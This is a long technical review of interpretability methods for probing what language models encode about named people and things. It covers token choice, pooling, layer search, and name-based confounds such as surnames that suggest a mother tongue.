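An answer can depend on more than a name and a relation. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020, so to complete "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" correctly, a model has to combine the year with the name. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* traced information about the year along two routes in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

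In one route, information about the year passes through the subject's name. Blocking attention from the name to the year in the early and middle layers impaired the model's answers. The researchers then copied the activation at the last subject token from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with a different year. This raised the score of the answer that was true in the copied year, lowered the score of the answer for the receiving prompt's year, and barely changed the scores of answers for other years. A year component estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the activation carried more than a general marker for the year.

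On the other route, the final token reads the year directly, from the middle layers upwards. Adding only this signal to a run with a different year recovered 37% to 49% of the score difference between the two answers. When the researchers froze the MLPs at the final token, the recovery fell to 1% or less. The MLPs in the upper layers therefore have to turn the signal from the year into a preference for a club. On this route, a probe at the final token might detect "2020" several layers before "Juventus".

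The two effects are roughly additive, but their relative size depends on the question. The name route accounted for 64% to 75% of the combined effect for political offices and 20% to 46% for sports teams. Some time-dependent facts should therefore be easier than others for a probe on the name to read. The name route exists only if the year comes before the name.

### When the prompt contradicts the fact

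Text before the question can also supply a false answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small preferred the false answer in 96% of 10,000 cases. In early layers, the score for "Apple" was highest at "iPhone" and the score for "Google" was highest at "Google". Both answers reached the final token after six or seven of the 12 layers.

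The heads that favored "Apple" at the final token attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than getting "Apple" from "iPhone". Multiplying two of these heads' attention to "Google" by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

Two replications considerably changed the interpretation. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main measurements but noticed that many subjects were products whose names contain the answer, such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". In categories without such names, GPT-2's score for the true answer was not high at the subject. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the answer inside the name in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. The model gave the true answer in 71% of those cases and 23% of the others when the two heads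 were strengthened tenfold.

The two heads seem to suppress copying in general, which helps only when the text to copy is wrong. They are not specialized in detecting falsehoods, since strengthening them made GPT-2 less likely to repeat the true answer when Campregher and colleagues put it in the first sentence.

In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found the true answer most strongly at the last token of the relation in the first sentence, such as "by" in "developed by", rather than at the subject. At the first "by", the model is about to predict the next word and has not yet seen "Google", so "Apple" should score highly there. The result therefore need not mean that the fact is absent at the name. Scores for vocabulary words are good at finding answers the model is about to give but poor at finding attributes at a name, where the requested attribute rarely ranks near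 the top.

The form of the prompt affects how strongly it overrides memory. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 5% to almost 50%. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which attention heads that favored memory or context switched roles when the conflict between the two changed slightly. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which even unrelated passages stopped six models from giving their learned answer in over 60% of cases.

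Suppose a prompt states "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is French" and then ends with "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The first "Merkel" comes before "French", so the false statement cannot affect its activation. The activation at the second "Merkel" can reflect the false statement, and the one at the final "is" may encode both French and German. A probe that returns "French" at the final "is" could accurately read the answer the model is about to give and still reveal nothing about what the model learned in training.

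### What this means for a probe

The same activation at a name may support separate probes for many attributes, such as mother tongue, occupation and birthplace, regardless of which one the prompt is about.

At the final prompt token, what a probe finds depends much more on the layer. Low layers hold little information about the subject, middle layers hold the type of answer, and upper layers hold mostly the attribute the prompt asks for, with weaker traces of other attributes. A probe for Merkel's occupation might still work at the end of a prompt about her mother tongue, because a linear classifier can detect a direction too weak to affect how the model ranks words. None of the experiments above used trained probes to test this, so it is unknown how much accuracy the probe would lose.

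Sometimes little information about the subject reaches the final token. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compared final-token activations in Llama-3-8B for correct answers and two kinds of wrong ones. When a wrong answer had little connection to the subject, the activations stayed clustered, mostly reflecting the prompts' shared wording. When a wrong answer was based on associations with the subject, the activations spread out from the middle layers onwards, as they did for correct answers. Strong subject information at the final token therefore doesn't show that the model recalled a fact. For Daniel Ceccaldi, the French actor with the Italian-sounding surname, a probe there could return "Italian" only because the model is about to output it.

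## Choosing the token to read

The last token of a person's name is the best default place to collect activations when probing for a fact about them, such as their mother tongue, because information about the person gathers there. Other positions suit other questions, and each has its own confounds.

| Position | Text it can draw on | What it tends to hold | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name token ("Angela") | Everything up to "Angela" | The word itself and what is typical of people called Angela | Gender, age and nationality associated with the first name |
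| Last subject token ("Merkel") | The whole name and everything before it | Many facts about the person, including ones the prompt doesn't ask for | The form of the surname; other people mentioned earlier |
| Token after the name | The name, everything before it and the next word | Much less about the person | Differences in the word that follows |
| Final prompt token | The whole prompt | The type of answer in middle layers, the answer itself in upper layers | Guesses; false statements in the prompt |
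| End of an appended sentence that asks for the attribute | The original text and the added sentence | The model's answer to the added sentence | Guesses that the added sentence prompts |
| Several tokens pooled | Everything up to the last token pooled | A mixture | Any single revealing token; the number of tokens |

In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the token after the name is also the final prompt token. The two differ in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", where the token after the name is "'s". The token after the name is a weak place to look for facts, since Geva and colleagues found far fewer related words there than at the end of the name. It is still useful for comparison because, if the same token follows every name, its embedding is the same for everyone, and a probe can't succeed by recognizing the embedding of "Merkel". However, attention may have copied information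 about the surname to that position.

The first name token can hold facts about a particular person only if earlier text has identified that person. In an article that has introduced Angela Merkel, the next "Angela" may well hold facts about her.

### Names of several tokens

Most names span more than one token. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) probes a set of places and historical figures, and Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of their names, with a median of three tokens per name. The activation at the last token therefore usually starts as the embedding of a fragment of the name, and attention has to bring in information from the earlier tokens.

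Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed how the first layer of GPT-2 begins this process. They worked from the model's weights alone, without running it on any text, and split each attention score into six terms. One of them depends on the embeddings of the two tokens:

T(i, j) = e(i) W e(j)ᵀ / (σ(i) σ(j))

Here e(i) is the embedding of the current token, e(j) is the embedding of an earlier token, W combines the weights of one attention head, and the σ values come from a normalization step. When the current token is "Jackson", the earlier tokens with the highest values in one head are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Other terms depend on position and increase attention to nearby tokens. Together, these terms make "Jackson" attend strongly to a "Michael" just before it.

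After a model combines the tokens of a name or word, the individual tokens become harder to read from its activations. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe used the activation at one position to predict the token there, the next token, or one of the three before it. At the last token of a name or of an ordinary word that spans several tokens, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. This drop, which they call token erasure, did not occur at earlier tokens of a name.

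The evidence for erasure doesn't show that it would stop a probe in the middle layers from detecting a German-sounding surname. That evidence comes from probes trained on general text, and a probe trained only on names might still detect traces of the tokens. A probe for mother tongue can also work without the exact token, as long as some sign remains that the name looks German.

Erasure is also not a dependable way to find where a name ends. Feucht and colleagues used the drop in probe accuracy to compute a score for finding groups of tokens that the model treats as a unit. With Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the groups found in Wikipedia text were multi-token names or words. With Llama-3-8b, only 5% were, although some of the others were meaningful phrases.

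### When the model resolves a name

The model takes several layers to resolve whom a name refers to. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Patchscopes* by having the model generate descriptions from its own activations. They used a second prompt that listed a few other subjects with short descriptions and ended in a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's activation with the one from the last token of the name, and the model then continued the prompt with a description.

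For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model Vicuna 13B described a country when given activations from layers 1 to 3 and a royal title when given those from layers 4 and 5. It did not describe Diana herself until layer 6. A probe on one of the first three layers would probably read facts about Wales.

The researchers repeated the test with 200 very popular and 200 obscure subjects. The descriptions grew more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then slowly grew less similar, perhaps because traces of the placeholder interfered. The descriptions of obscure subjects were much worse. The model continues to compute after the copy, so the test shows what it can work out from an activation, which may be more than a linear probe can read from it.

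The same method can extract a single attribute. To test whether an activation from the name "United States" contains the country's largest city, the researchers copied it in place of "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x". On 12 such tasks in GPT-J, Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six and significantly less accurate on one. For the chief executives of companies, its accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 5.0% for the probe. But the comparison favored Patchscopes, because six of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe, and Patchscopes got credit if the answer appeared within 20 tokens after copying into any one of the model's layers.

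### Does the last token hold the whole name?

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name can be recovered from the activation at its last token. They fed that single activation back into the model, along with a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. When Phi-2 could also copy the name from the original sentence, its score rose from 64% to 93%.

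The last token of a name often does not hold the full spelling. Rare names were the hardest to recover, and a name's frequency in training text mattered more than its number of tokens. When the researchers replaced the names with random three-token sequences, Phi-2 recovered only 9% without context, which suggests that models treat names as units.

Morand and colleagues think this challenges the common assumption that the last token captures the full meaning of the name. But a model can lose the spelling of a name and still keep facts about its bearer. The last token of "Mandelbrot" might encode "mathematician" even if nobody can reconstruct "Mand" from it.

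Trained probes give more direct evidence on facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps from the activation at the last subject token to the vector that the model uses to output the first token of the answer. They fitted these maps at every layer of five models, for people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. They tested the maps on subjects that were not in the training data. They scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer among all vocabulary tokens.

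For people, the score averaged 0.69 at the best layer. It was already 0.44 at layer 0, where the activation is only the embedding of the name's last token. No recall has happened by then, so the 0.44 must come from the form of that token and from answers that are common for everyone. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is better evidence of recalled facts than the 0.69 alone, but later layers also combine the parts of the name, which can make cues such as the name's origin easier to read.

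A researcher may also simply pick the wrong token. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* gives an example in which the dataset marks "Bob Bourne" as the subject, but the model's attention focuses on "Bob Bourne's father". A probe at "Bourne" would then read an activation for the wrong person. Printing the selected token for a sample of prompts before training the probe can help catch this mistake.

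### The order of the prompt

Because of the causal mask, the relation can influence what the model encodes at the name only if the relation comes first. A researcher who wants to know what the model encodes about Merkel whenever it reads her name should put the name first or present it alone. *World Properties without World Models* presents each name alone, except that for Llama-2 it puts a beginning-of-text marker before the name. The marker keeps a single-token name out of the first position, which many models depend on regardless of the token there.

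When the relation comes before the name, the causal mask lets the model use it to bring out the relevant attribute at the name, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Training a probe under each order would help show how much the relation contributes. If "German" is easier to read at "Merkel" when "mother tongue" comes first, the difference comes from the earlier wording.

When a text is repeated, the model's representation of a name at its second mention can include information from words that followed the first. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) feeds each sentence to the model twice and reads the name at its second mention. This suits the paper's goal of identifying whom a name refers to in context. It is risky for testing recall, because the representation can pick up an attribute that the sentence states or implies.

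A probe can also pick up a trait that belongs to another person in the text. In *Slot Machines*, tokens that described one character also carried the previous character's trait, but in a different direction of the activation space (the probe weights for the two had a correlation of 0.11). The model used only the information about the current character to answer questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?", but a probe can learn to read either kind. In a list of German politicians, for example, a probe might get "German" from the previous person. Using one person per prompt avoids this. The traits in *Slot Machines* came from the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether facts learned in training carry over to the next person's tokens in the same way.

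### Adding a sentence that asks for the attribute

The final prompt token can draw on the whole prompt, but information about the subject reaches it late, as Agarwal found, and a probe there may find even less if the text doesn't ask for anything. *NER Retriever* (2025) compares two ways to represent a named thing when searching for others of the same type. Activations from the last token of the name scored 0.19, and those from a marker at the end of the text scored 0.03. The score is the share of correct results among the top R, where R is the total number of correct results. Using both activations was no better than using the name alone. The comparison concerns types of things, not specific facts about them, but it is a reason not to read the end of a text by default.

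One remedy is to append an unfinished sentence about the attribute. After an article about Merkel, a researcher might add "The mother tongue of this person is" and read the activation at "is". Every example then ends in the same words, so differences in the last word can't help the probe. This also works on text without a name, as when probing what a chatbot has inferred about its user's age or education.

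However, the added sentence changes the computation. The model may work out the attribute only because the added sentence calls for it, so a successful probe doesn't show that the attribute was already encoded while the model was processing the article. For Daniel Ceccaldi, the French actor with the Italian-sounding surname, the added sentence could lead the model to infer "Italian" when it otherwise wouldn't have. If a second probe succeeds at the last token before the added sentence, the attribute was already readable there, but if it fails, the attribute may still have been present at some other token.

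Patchscopes is a stricter alternative. It also prompts the model for the attribute, but it passes on only one activation from the original text, so the model can't read the answer elsewhere in the article. That activation may still contain information from the text before it.

### Pooling several tokens

Instead of choosing one token, a probe can combine several. Let h(1) to h(n) be the activations of the selected tokens at one layer, and let w be the probe's weight vector. Leaving out the constant b, the main options are:

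| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Last token | w · h(n) |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ_t w · h(t) |
| Maximum | max_t w · h(t) |
| Attention | Σ_t α(t) v · h(t), with α(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σ_j exp(q · h(j)) |

In attention pooling, training sets both q, which determines each token's weight, and v, which scores each token. Averaging the activations before applying a linear probe gives the same score as applying the probe to each token and averaging the scores, but the two results can differ if the probe has nonlinear layers.

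Taking the maximum probe score across tokens is risky for names. In a hypothetical example, a tokenizer splits "Daniel Ceccaldi" into three tokens, and a probe for "Italian" scores them −1, 4 and −3. The middle token looks Italian, while the last one reflects the model's information about the actor. Neither the last-token score of −3 nor the mean of 0 favors "Italian", but the maximum of 4 does, because it comes from the misleading middle token.

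*PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 methods for choosing or combining tokens, including the mean over all tokens inside names and the mean over the final token of every word. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, also averaged within a moving window of ten tokens and took the highest average. This helps when a long text contains a short harmful passage, because a mean over the whole text would dilute the passage's signal.

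The most relevant evidence for facts about entities comes from Morand and colleagues, who trained a linear map on 50 examples to predict a landmark's country from Phi-2's representation of its name. With the last token of the name, 74% of the predicted countries were exactly right. Averaging the name's tokens made the predictions worse, and results for other relations were similar. But averaging made it easier to reconstruct the name itself. At the embedding layer, for instance, it raised the share of names recovered without context from 33% to 51%. For a mother-tongue probe, averaging could therefore weaken the signal for the fact and strengthen the cue from the name.

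Other recent comparisons concern different properties, and the best method depends on where the evidence lies. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether probes could tell true answers from false ones and positive reviews from negative ones, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Probes that read the last token scored 0.957 to 0.983. Taking the maximum was worse in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10. Taking the mean was worse for truth by 0.007 to 0.016 and better for reviews by 0.006 to 0.015, but the gains for reviews were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

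The test put the maximum at a disadvantage, because Sadeghi and Becker fitted the probe only on last tokens and then applied it to all the others. A probe trained on every token might do better.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that no one choice of token worked best for every behaviour. Methods that used every token were better at detecting high-stakes conversations, with an AUROC of 0.737 to 0.774 on new data, compared with about 0.69 for the last token. The last token was best for detecting replies that flatter the user by agreeing with a false claim, with an AUROC of 0.879. The replies in that dataset shared a template and differed mainly in their final words, so averaging over all tokens diluted the difference.

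A choice of token that works about as well as another on familiar data can also do worse on unfamiliar data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how reliable a model's answers were, scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On data like the training data, averaging the answer's tokens scored 0.58 and reading its last token scored 0.57. On unfamiliar data, the two methods scored 0.27 and 0.20 on average. The advantage of averaging the tokens came from probes trained on a different kind of task, which scored 0.25 with that method and 0.09 with the last token.

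This is a good reason to average when predicting whether an answer is reliable, but not to average the tokens of a name. Information about reliability may be spread over a whole answer, while facts about a person are concentrated at one token. It is not yet known whether averaging would make probes for such facts hold up better on new data.

### Searching without picking a lucky result

A model with 32 layers and six candidate token positions gives 192 combinations of layer and position, and some of them will score well by luck. Suppose the probes all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test set has 200 people. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the best of the 192 would on average be about 2.7 standard errors above the true accuracy, or roughly 79%. In practice, neighboring layers have similar activations,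 so their scores are correlated, which makes the inflation smaller but doesn't remove it.

The solution is to choose on one set of people and test on another:

1. Divide the people into training, validation and test sets, keeping all prompts about one person in the same set.
2. Train a probe for every combination of layer and position, and score each one on the validation set.
3. Choose one combination, and report the validation scores of all of them.
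4. Score the chosen probe on the test set once.

Prompt wordings, pooling methods and penalties on large weights belong in the same search, because trying many of them can also produce a good score by chance. With little data, cross-validation, which divides the training data into parts and tests on each in turn, can replace the separate validation set. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layer this way and kept matched pairs of examples in the same part.

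Another option is to fix the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker used a layer about 44% of the way up each model, then reported results at ten depths to check the choice. At depths from three-eighths of the way up, the AUROC for a given model and property varied by at most 0.04. They also picked the best layer on one held-out set and measured it on another, where the original layer's AUROC was within 0.006 of the best layer's.

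The full grid shows whether a good result is part of a pattern. Activations usually change gradually from layer to layer, so a high score at layer 17 with poor scores at layers 16 and 18 is probably luck. The same reasoning doesn't apply to positions, where a large difference between "Angela" and "Merkel" is expected because only the activations at "Merkel" can contain information about the whole name.

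Probes with similar validation scores can perform very differently on new data. Stacey and colleagues found that probes on middle-layer activations scored 0.58 on familiar data, and those on final-layer activations scored 0.52. On unfamiliar data, the scores were 0.27 and 0.06. If a probe has to work on other kinds of people or prompts, the validation set should include some that differ from the training set, and the test set should differ from both.

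Even a careful search can choose a combination where the probe reads the name instead of the fact. If most people in the validation set have names that match their mother tongue, accuracy may be highest where the form of the surname is easiest to read. A separate grid for people like Daniel Ceccaldi, whose names suggest the wrong language, would reveal this.

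## Names that give the answer away

People called Schmidt often speak German and people called Ceccaldi often speak Italian, so a probe for mother tongue can do well using names alone. Its accuracy then depends on how closely names track mother tongue in the data. Researchers can estimate how close that link is by predicting mother tongue from the spelling of the name, without using a language model's activations.

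### How much a name reveals

In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, Inoshita (2026) tested how well a name predicts which of 99 nationalities a person has. A simple classifier that saw only sequences of one to four characters got 48% of test names right, where random guessing would get about 1%. It got 68% right when choosing among 14 regions and 77% when choosing among six continents. Two neural networks trained on the same names got about 45% right on nationality.

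GPT-4.1-mini scored 71% to 78% at guessing nationality from names with ordinary prompts. It reached 82% when Inoshita had it list famous people with the same or a similar name and took the most common nationality among them. The model may have recognized some of the people in the test set, so these scores are a less useful measure of what a name's form reveals. It often labeled Welsh people British, and Australian or Jamaican people American. Names barely distinguish countries that share a language and naming customs, so mother tongue is probably easier to guess from a name than nationality.

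First names reveal gender in a similar way. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) put 470 first names, some of them ambiguous, into the same 240 sentences, so that only the name varied. They tested four models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on the averaged activations identified the more common gender among a name's bearers in 62% to 77% of cases.

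They also computed a gender direction from word pairs such as "she" and "he", without using any names. In Llama-3.1-8B, a name's position along this direction predicted gender with 75% accuracy, the same as the full activation. In Mistral-7B, it was somewhat less accurate than the full activation, at 68% against 74%. Because the direction was computed without names, these results can't come from a probe memorizing them, which is good evidence that the models themselves connect names with gender.

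The surrounding text also affects a name's representation. In "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?", the representation of the second "Jody" shifts towards female. Replacing "nurse" with "comedian" shifts it towards male. The first "Jody" can't shift because the causal mask prevents it from attending to the occupation, which comes later.

### Filtering out helpful names

Poerner and colleagues compare BERT to a quiz contestant who gives the right native language for Jean Marais and then says "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi. The contestant scores 50% but may not know either fact. BERT was right about only one of the five French-speaking actors in their example, Marais. Its wrong answers included Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane.

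To measure how much such guesses contribute, they took LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, and removed questions with two filters:

1. **String-match filter.** It deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12% of all questions, and 81% of those about manufacturers.
2. **Person-name filter.** It asks BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language:", and then does the same for "Marais". If the right answer is among BERT's top three for either part of the name, it deletes the question. For other relations the filter asks about a country or city instead. It removed 63% of questions about the languages a person used, 58% of those about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

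A fact is deleted if any one part of the name gives the answer away. For the Swedish speaker Tommy Nilsson, BERT ranked Swedish first for "Nilsson" but did not rank it in the top three for "Tommy".

For comparison, Poerner and colleagues built a version of BERT that has no access to a name's spelling. It replaces the name's tokens with a single vector for the person or thing, learned from Wikipedia's text and links. The scores below are the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over relations.

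| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-base with entity vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 29.1 |
| After the string-match filter | 22.3 | 29.2 |
| After both filters | 20.2 | 28.2 |

The two models score about equally well on the full benchmark, but they are eight points apart once the helpful names are removed. A larger BERT's score also dropped, from 30.6 to 23.0.

The person-name filter seems to matter little in these averages because it applies to only seven relations, but it accounts for nearly all the change in the native-language relation. There, BERT-base's score fell from 72.2% on 977 questions to 45.8% on the 415 that remained, so the model must have answered about 92% of the deleted questions correctly. The version with entity vectors fell only from 85.8% to 81.9%.

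The remaining 45.8% may still include guesses. The filter catches a name only if BERT's answer to one particular question shows the association, and a model could guess a common language without using the name. The filter is also based on BERT's associations. Another model may associate different names with different languages, so researchers should rerun the filter on the model they want to probe.

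Deleting questions whose names give the answer away might well remove the one about Angela Merkel's native language, even if the model has learned the answer as a fact. Of the names that remain, some suggest no particular language and others suggest the wrong one, so a single score on the filtered questions can't show how a model or probe does when the name is misleading.

### Token count and frequency

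The spelling of a name also affects how many tokens it has. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) examines 5,748 first names from American voter files. Names common among white people or among men were more likely to be a single token for BERT. Frequent words tend to get their own token, so token count also tracks how often a name occurs in training text.

To separate these factors, An and Rudinger chose up to 30 names for each combination of race or ethnicity, gender and token count, 686 in all. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, whose right answers should not depend on anyone's name. For each name, they recorded how often BERT chose a wrong answer when it contained a particular word, such as "violent". They then tested whether they could predict from these errors which of two groups a name came from.

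Accuracy was close to 100% for almost every pair of groups, compared with 50% for random guessing, even when the groups differed only in race or ethnicity, only in gender, or only in token count. Exceptions included the single-token names of Asian men and Asian women, which the test could not separate. The results were also weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2. Names clustered only weakly by frequency.

This experiment measured answers, but a probe on activations at the last token of a name faces the same confound. The activation there starts as the embedding of either a whole name or a fragment, so a probe for ethnicity could score above chance just by distinguishing whole names from fragments. Comparing names with equal token counts avoids this, as long as the counts come from the tokenizer of the model being probed, since tokenizers can split the same name differently. For example, "Nancy" is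 one token in BERT but two in GPT-2.

A name can also be common without its bearer being famous. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often a particular form of a name occurs from how often texts mention its bearer under any name. For standard names, how often the bearer is mentioned predicts whether a model gets facts right, and the frequency of the name itself adds little. If the German speakers in a dataset are famous and the Italian speakers are obscure, a probe could therefore use fame to tell them apart. Matching the two groups on how often each person is mentioned would reduce this problem.

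*NameBERT* (2026) examines 1,041 questions whose answers are people's names and finds that GPT-4o's accuracy varied substantially with the origin of the name. English names were the largest group but did not have the highest accuracy, so group size does not explain the differences.

### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose, as an invented example, that a test set contains 1,000 people who speak either German or Italian. For 800 of them, the name suggests the language they actually speak. These are congruent cases. The other 200 are incongruent cases, in which the name suggests the wrong language. If a probe's accuracy is C on the congruent cases and I on the incongruent ones, then

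overall accuracy = 0.8 C + 0.2 I

balanced accuracy = (C + I) / 2

Balanced accuracy usually means the average over the possible answers. Here it is the average over the two kinds of case. Three invented probes show why it matters:

| Probe | Congruent | Incongruent | Overall | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the name | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Reads the name and something else | 96% | 56% | 88% | 76% |
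| Ignores the name | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Overall accuracy can't distinguish the probe that uses only the name from the one that ignores it. The probe with the highest overall accuracy, 88%, gets nearly half of the incongruent cases wrong.

With two languages, a probe that relies only on what the name suggests can't beat 50% balanced accuracy, because whatever it gains on congruent cases it loses on incongruent ones. A balanced accuracy of 76% therefore shows that the probe also uses other information, which could be either the fact or a cue that the researcher has overlooked.

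This argument requires German-sounding and Italian-sounding names to be equally common in the congruent and incongruent cases. Suppose instead that everyone speaks German, and that the congruent people all have German-sounding names while the incongruent people all have Italian-sounding ones. A probe that always answers "German" would then score 100% on both groups.

The 56% accuracy is also less certain when there are fewer incongruent cases. With 200 cases, its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. With 20, it is about 11 points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

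When a probe has more than two languages to choose from, its wrong answers are informative. "Italian" for Ceccaldi suggests that the probe is using the surname, while "Swedish" would suggest that it has picked up neither the fact nor the surname cue.

### Balancing the cases

Researchers can also make the name less useful during training, by giving some people more weight in the probe's loss than others. A person with name type n and language l gets the weight

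weight(n, l) = P(n) P(l) / P(n, l)

where P(n) and P(l) are the shares of that name type and that language in the data, and P(n, l) is the share of people with both. In the invented example, suppose that both languages and both name types are equally common. German speakers with German-sounding names then make up 40% of the data, and each gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625. German speakers with Italian-sounding names make up 10%, and each gets 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5. An incongruent person counts four times as much as a congruent one, and in the weighted data the type of name no longer predicts the language.

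With these weights, an estimate from 1,000 people is only about as precise as one from 640 people with equal weights. A simpler option is to drop congruent cases until the name no longer predicts the language, but this throws away more data.

Equal numbers of congruent and incongruent cases make the name useless as a clue only if there are two languages. With five equally common languages and half of the cases congruent, the name still gives the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. In that case, only 20% of cases should be congruent, and the rest should be spread evenly over the other four languages. The formula handles this automatically, but it works only if there are some people in every combination.

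Balancing removes only the cue that the researcher has labeled. If the labels describe surnames, the first name "Daniel" can still suggest French. People with incongruent names may also differ in other ways. For example, many have parents or grandparents from another country, and a probe might pick up on that instead.

Balancing the data also doesn't change what the model associates with a name. An and Rudinger tried to remove BERT's associations by retraining it on 16 times as many examples, with names spread evenly over demographic groups and token counts. BERT still treated the groups differently, which suggests that it had learned most of the associations in its original training. A probe trained on balanced data would still read activations that contain the model's name-based predictions.

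### Same name, different people

Comparing two people with the same name is a cleaner test, because a probe can't use the name to tell them apart. But identical prompts produce identical activations, so the prompt must include other text that identifies the person.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) does this with a short description, as in "Wei Zhang, who is a professor of mathematics at MIT working on PDEs". The description gives a role, an employer and a field, but none of the specific facts that earn credit for an answer. It can follow the name because the model answers at the end of the prompt. For a probe at "Zhang", the description would have to come first, as in "the MIT mathematician Wei Zhang", because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens.

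The description can also be a cue. "MIT" suggests an English speaker, so a probe might pick up information about the employer instead of the person. Running the same description with a different name would show how much the description contributes.

Another problem is that a name can bring up a famous person who shares it. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave GPT-2 XL sentences that ended in a first name and looked at the next word. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", the model gave "Trump" a probability of 99%. After "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was still 34%. These are first names in an old model, but the same could happen with full names, so a probe on an obscure person could return the attribute of a famous namesake.

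### Same person, different names

A researcher can also keep the person fixed and change the name. The novelist Joseph Conrad, born Józef Korzeniowski, was a native speaker of Polish. If a probe returns "Polish" for "Joseph Conrad", the form of the name can't be the reason. If it returns "Polish" only for "Józef Korzeniowski", it may be relying on the form of the name, or the model may lack the information that both names belong to the same man.

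Models differ in how well they make that connection. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for individual neurons needed to recall facts about a particular person or thing. In Qwen2.5-7B, it found much the same neurons when it changed the name's spelling, translated it or used an acronym. Results in other model families were much less consistent. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Pythia-12B was only modestly accurate when asked whether two names refer to the same thing.

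### Invented names

A model has no facts to recall about a person who doesn't exist, so invented names can help test whether a probe's score reflects recall. Suppose a probe trained on real people returns "German" as often for invented German-sounding names as for real German speakers. Its score on the real people would then be poor evidence of recall. The test would not show whether the probe had learned to associate German-sounding names with "German" or the model had guessed from the name, since both would produce the same answer.

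A probe's failure on invented names is harder to interpret. A model may process unfamiliar names differently from familiar ones, so the probe might fail even if it relies on the form of real names. A model can also associate an invented name with a real person, as happened with "Donald". Researchers have more control when they train a model from scratch on invented people, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies, because they can decide how names and facts are paired in the training text.

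### Holding out whole groups

If every surname is kept entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, a probe can't improve its test score by memorizing "Schmidt". It can still learn that names ending in "-mann" tend to be German, which also works for surnames it has never seen. Each family also needs to be kept in one set, because relatives can share a birthplace and a language even when their surnames differ, and they often appear in the same texts.

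Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took several precautions of this kind. They trained linear probes on Llama-2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and news headlines from the activation at the last token of each name. They kept all songs, films and books by the same creator together in either the training set or the test set, and did the same with New York buildings in the same complex.

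About a quarter of their world place names ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They changed such names to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the token "Iowa" directly. The change doesn't hide the state completely, because attention can still carry "Iowa" forward to "County".

Their probes predicted the locations of places around the world with an R² of 0.91 in the largest model. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. But Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could achieve a high score even if the model had no map at all. Suppose the model encodes only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn

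predicted latitude = Σ_c (average latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0)

and do the same for longitude. It would put every French town at the center of France. The geography would come from the labels used to train the probe, and not from the model.

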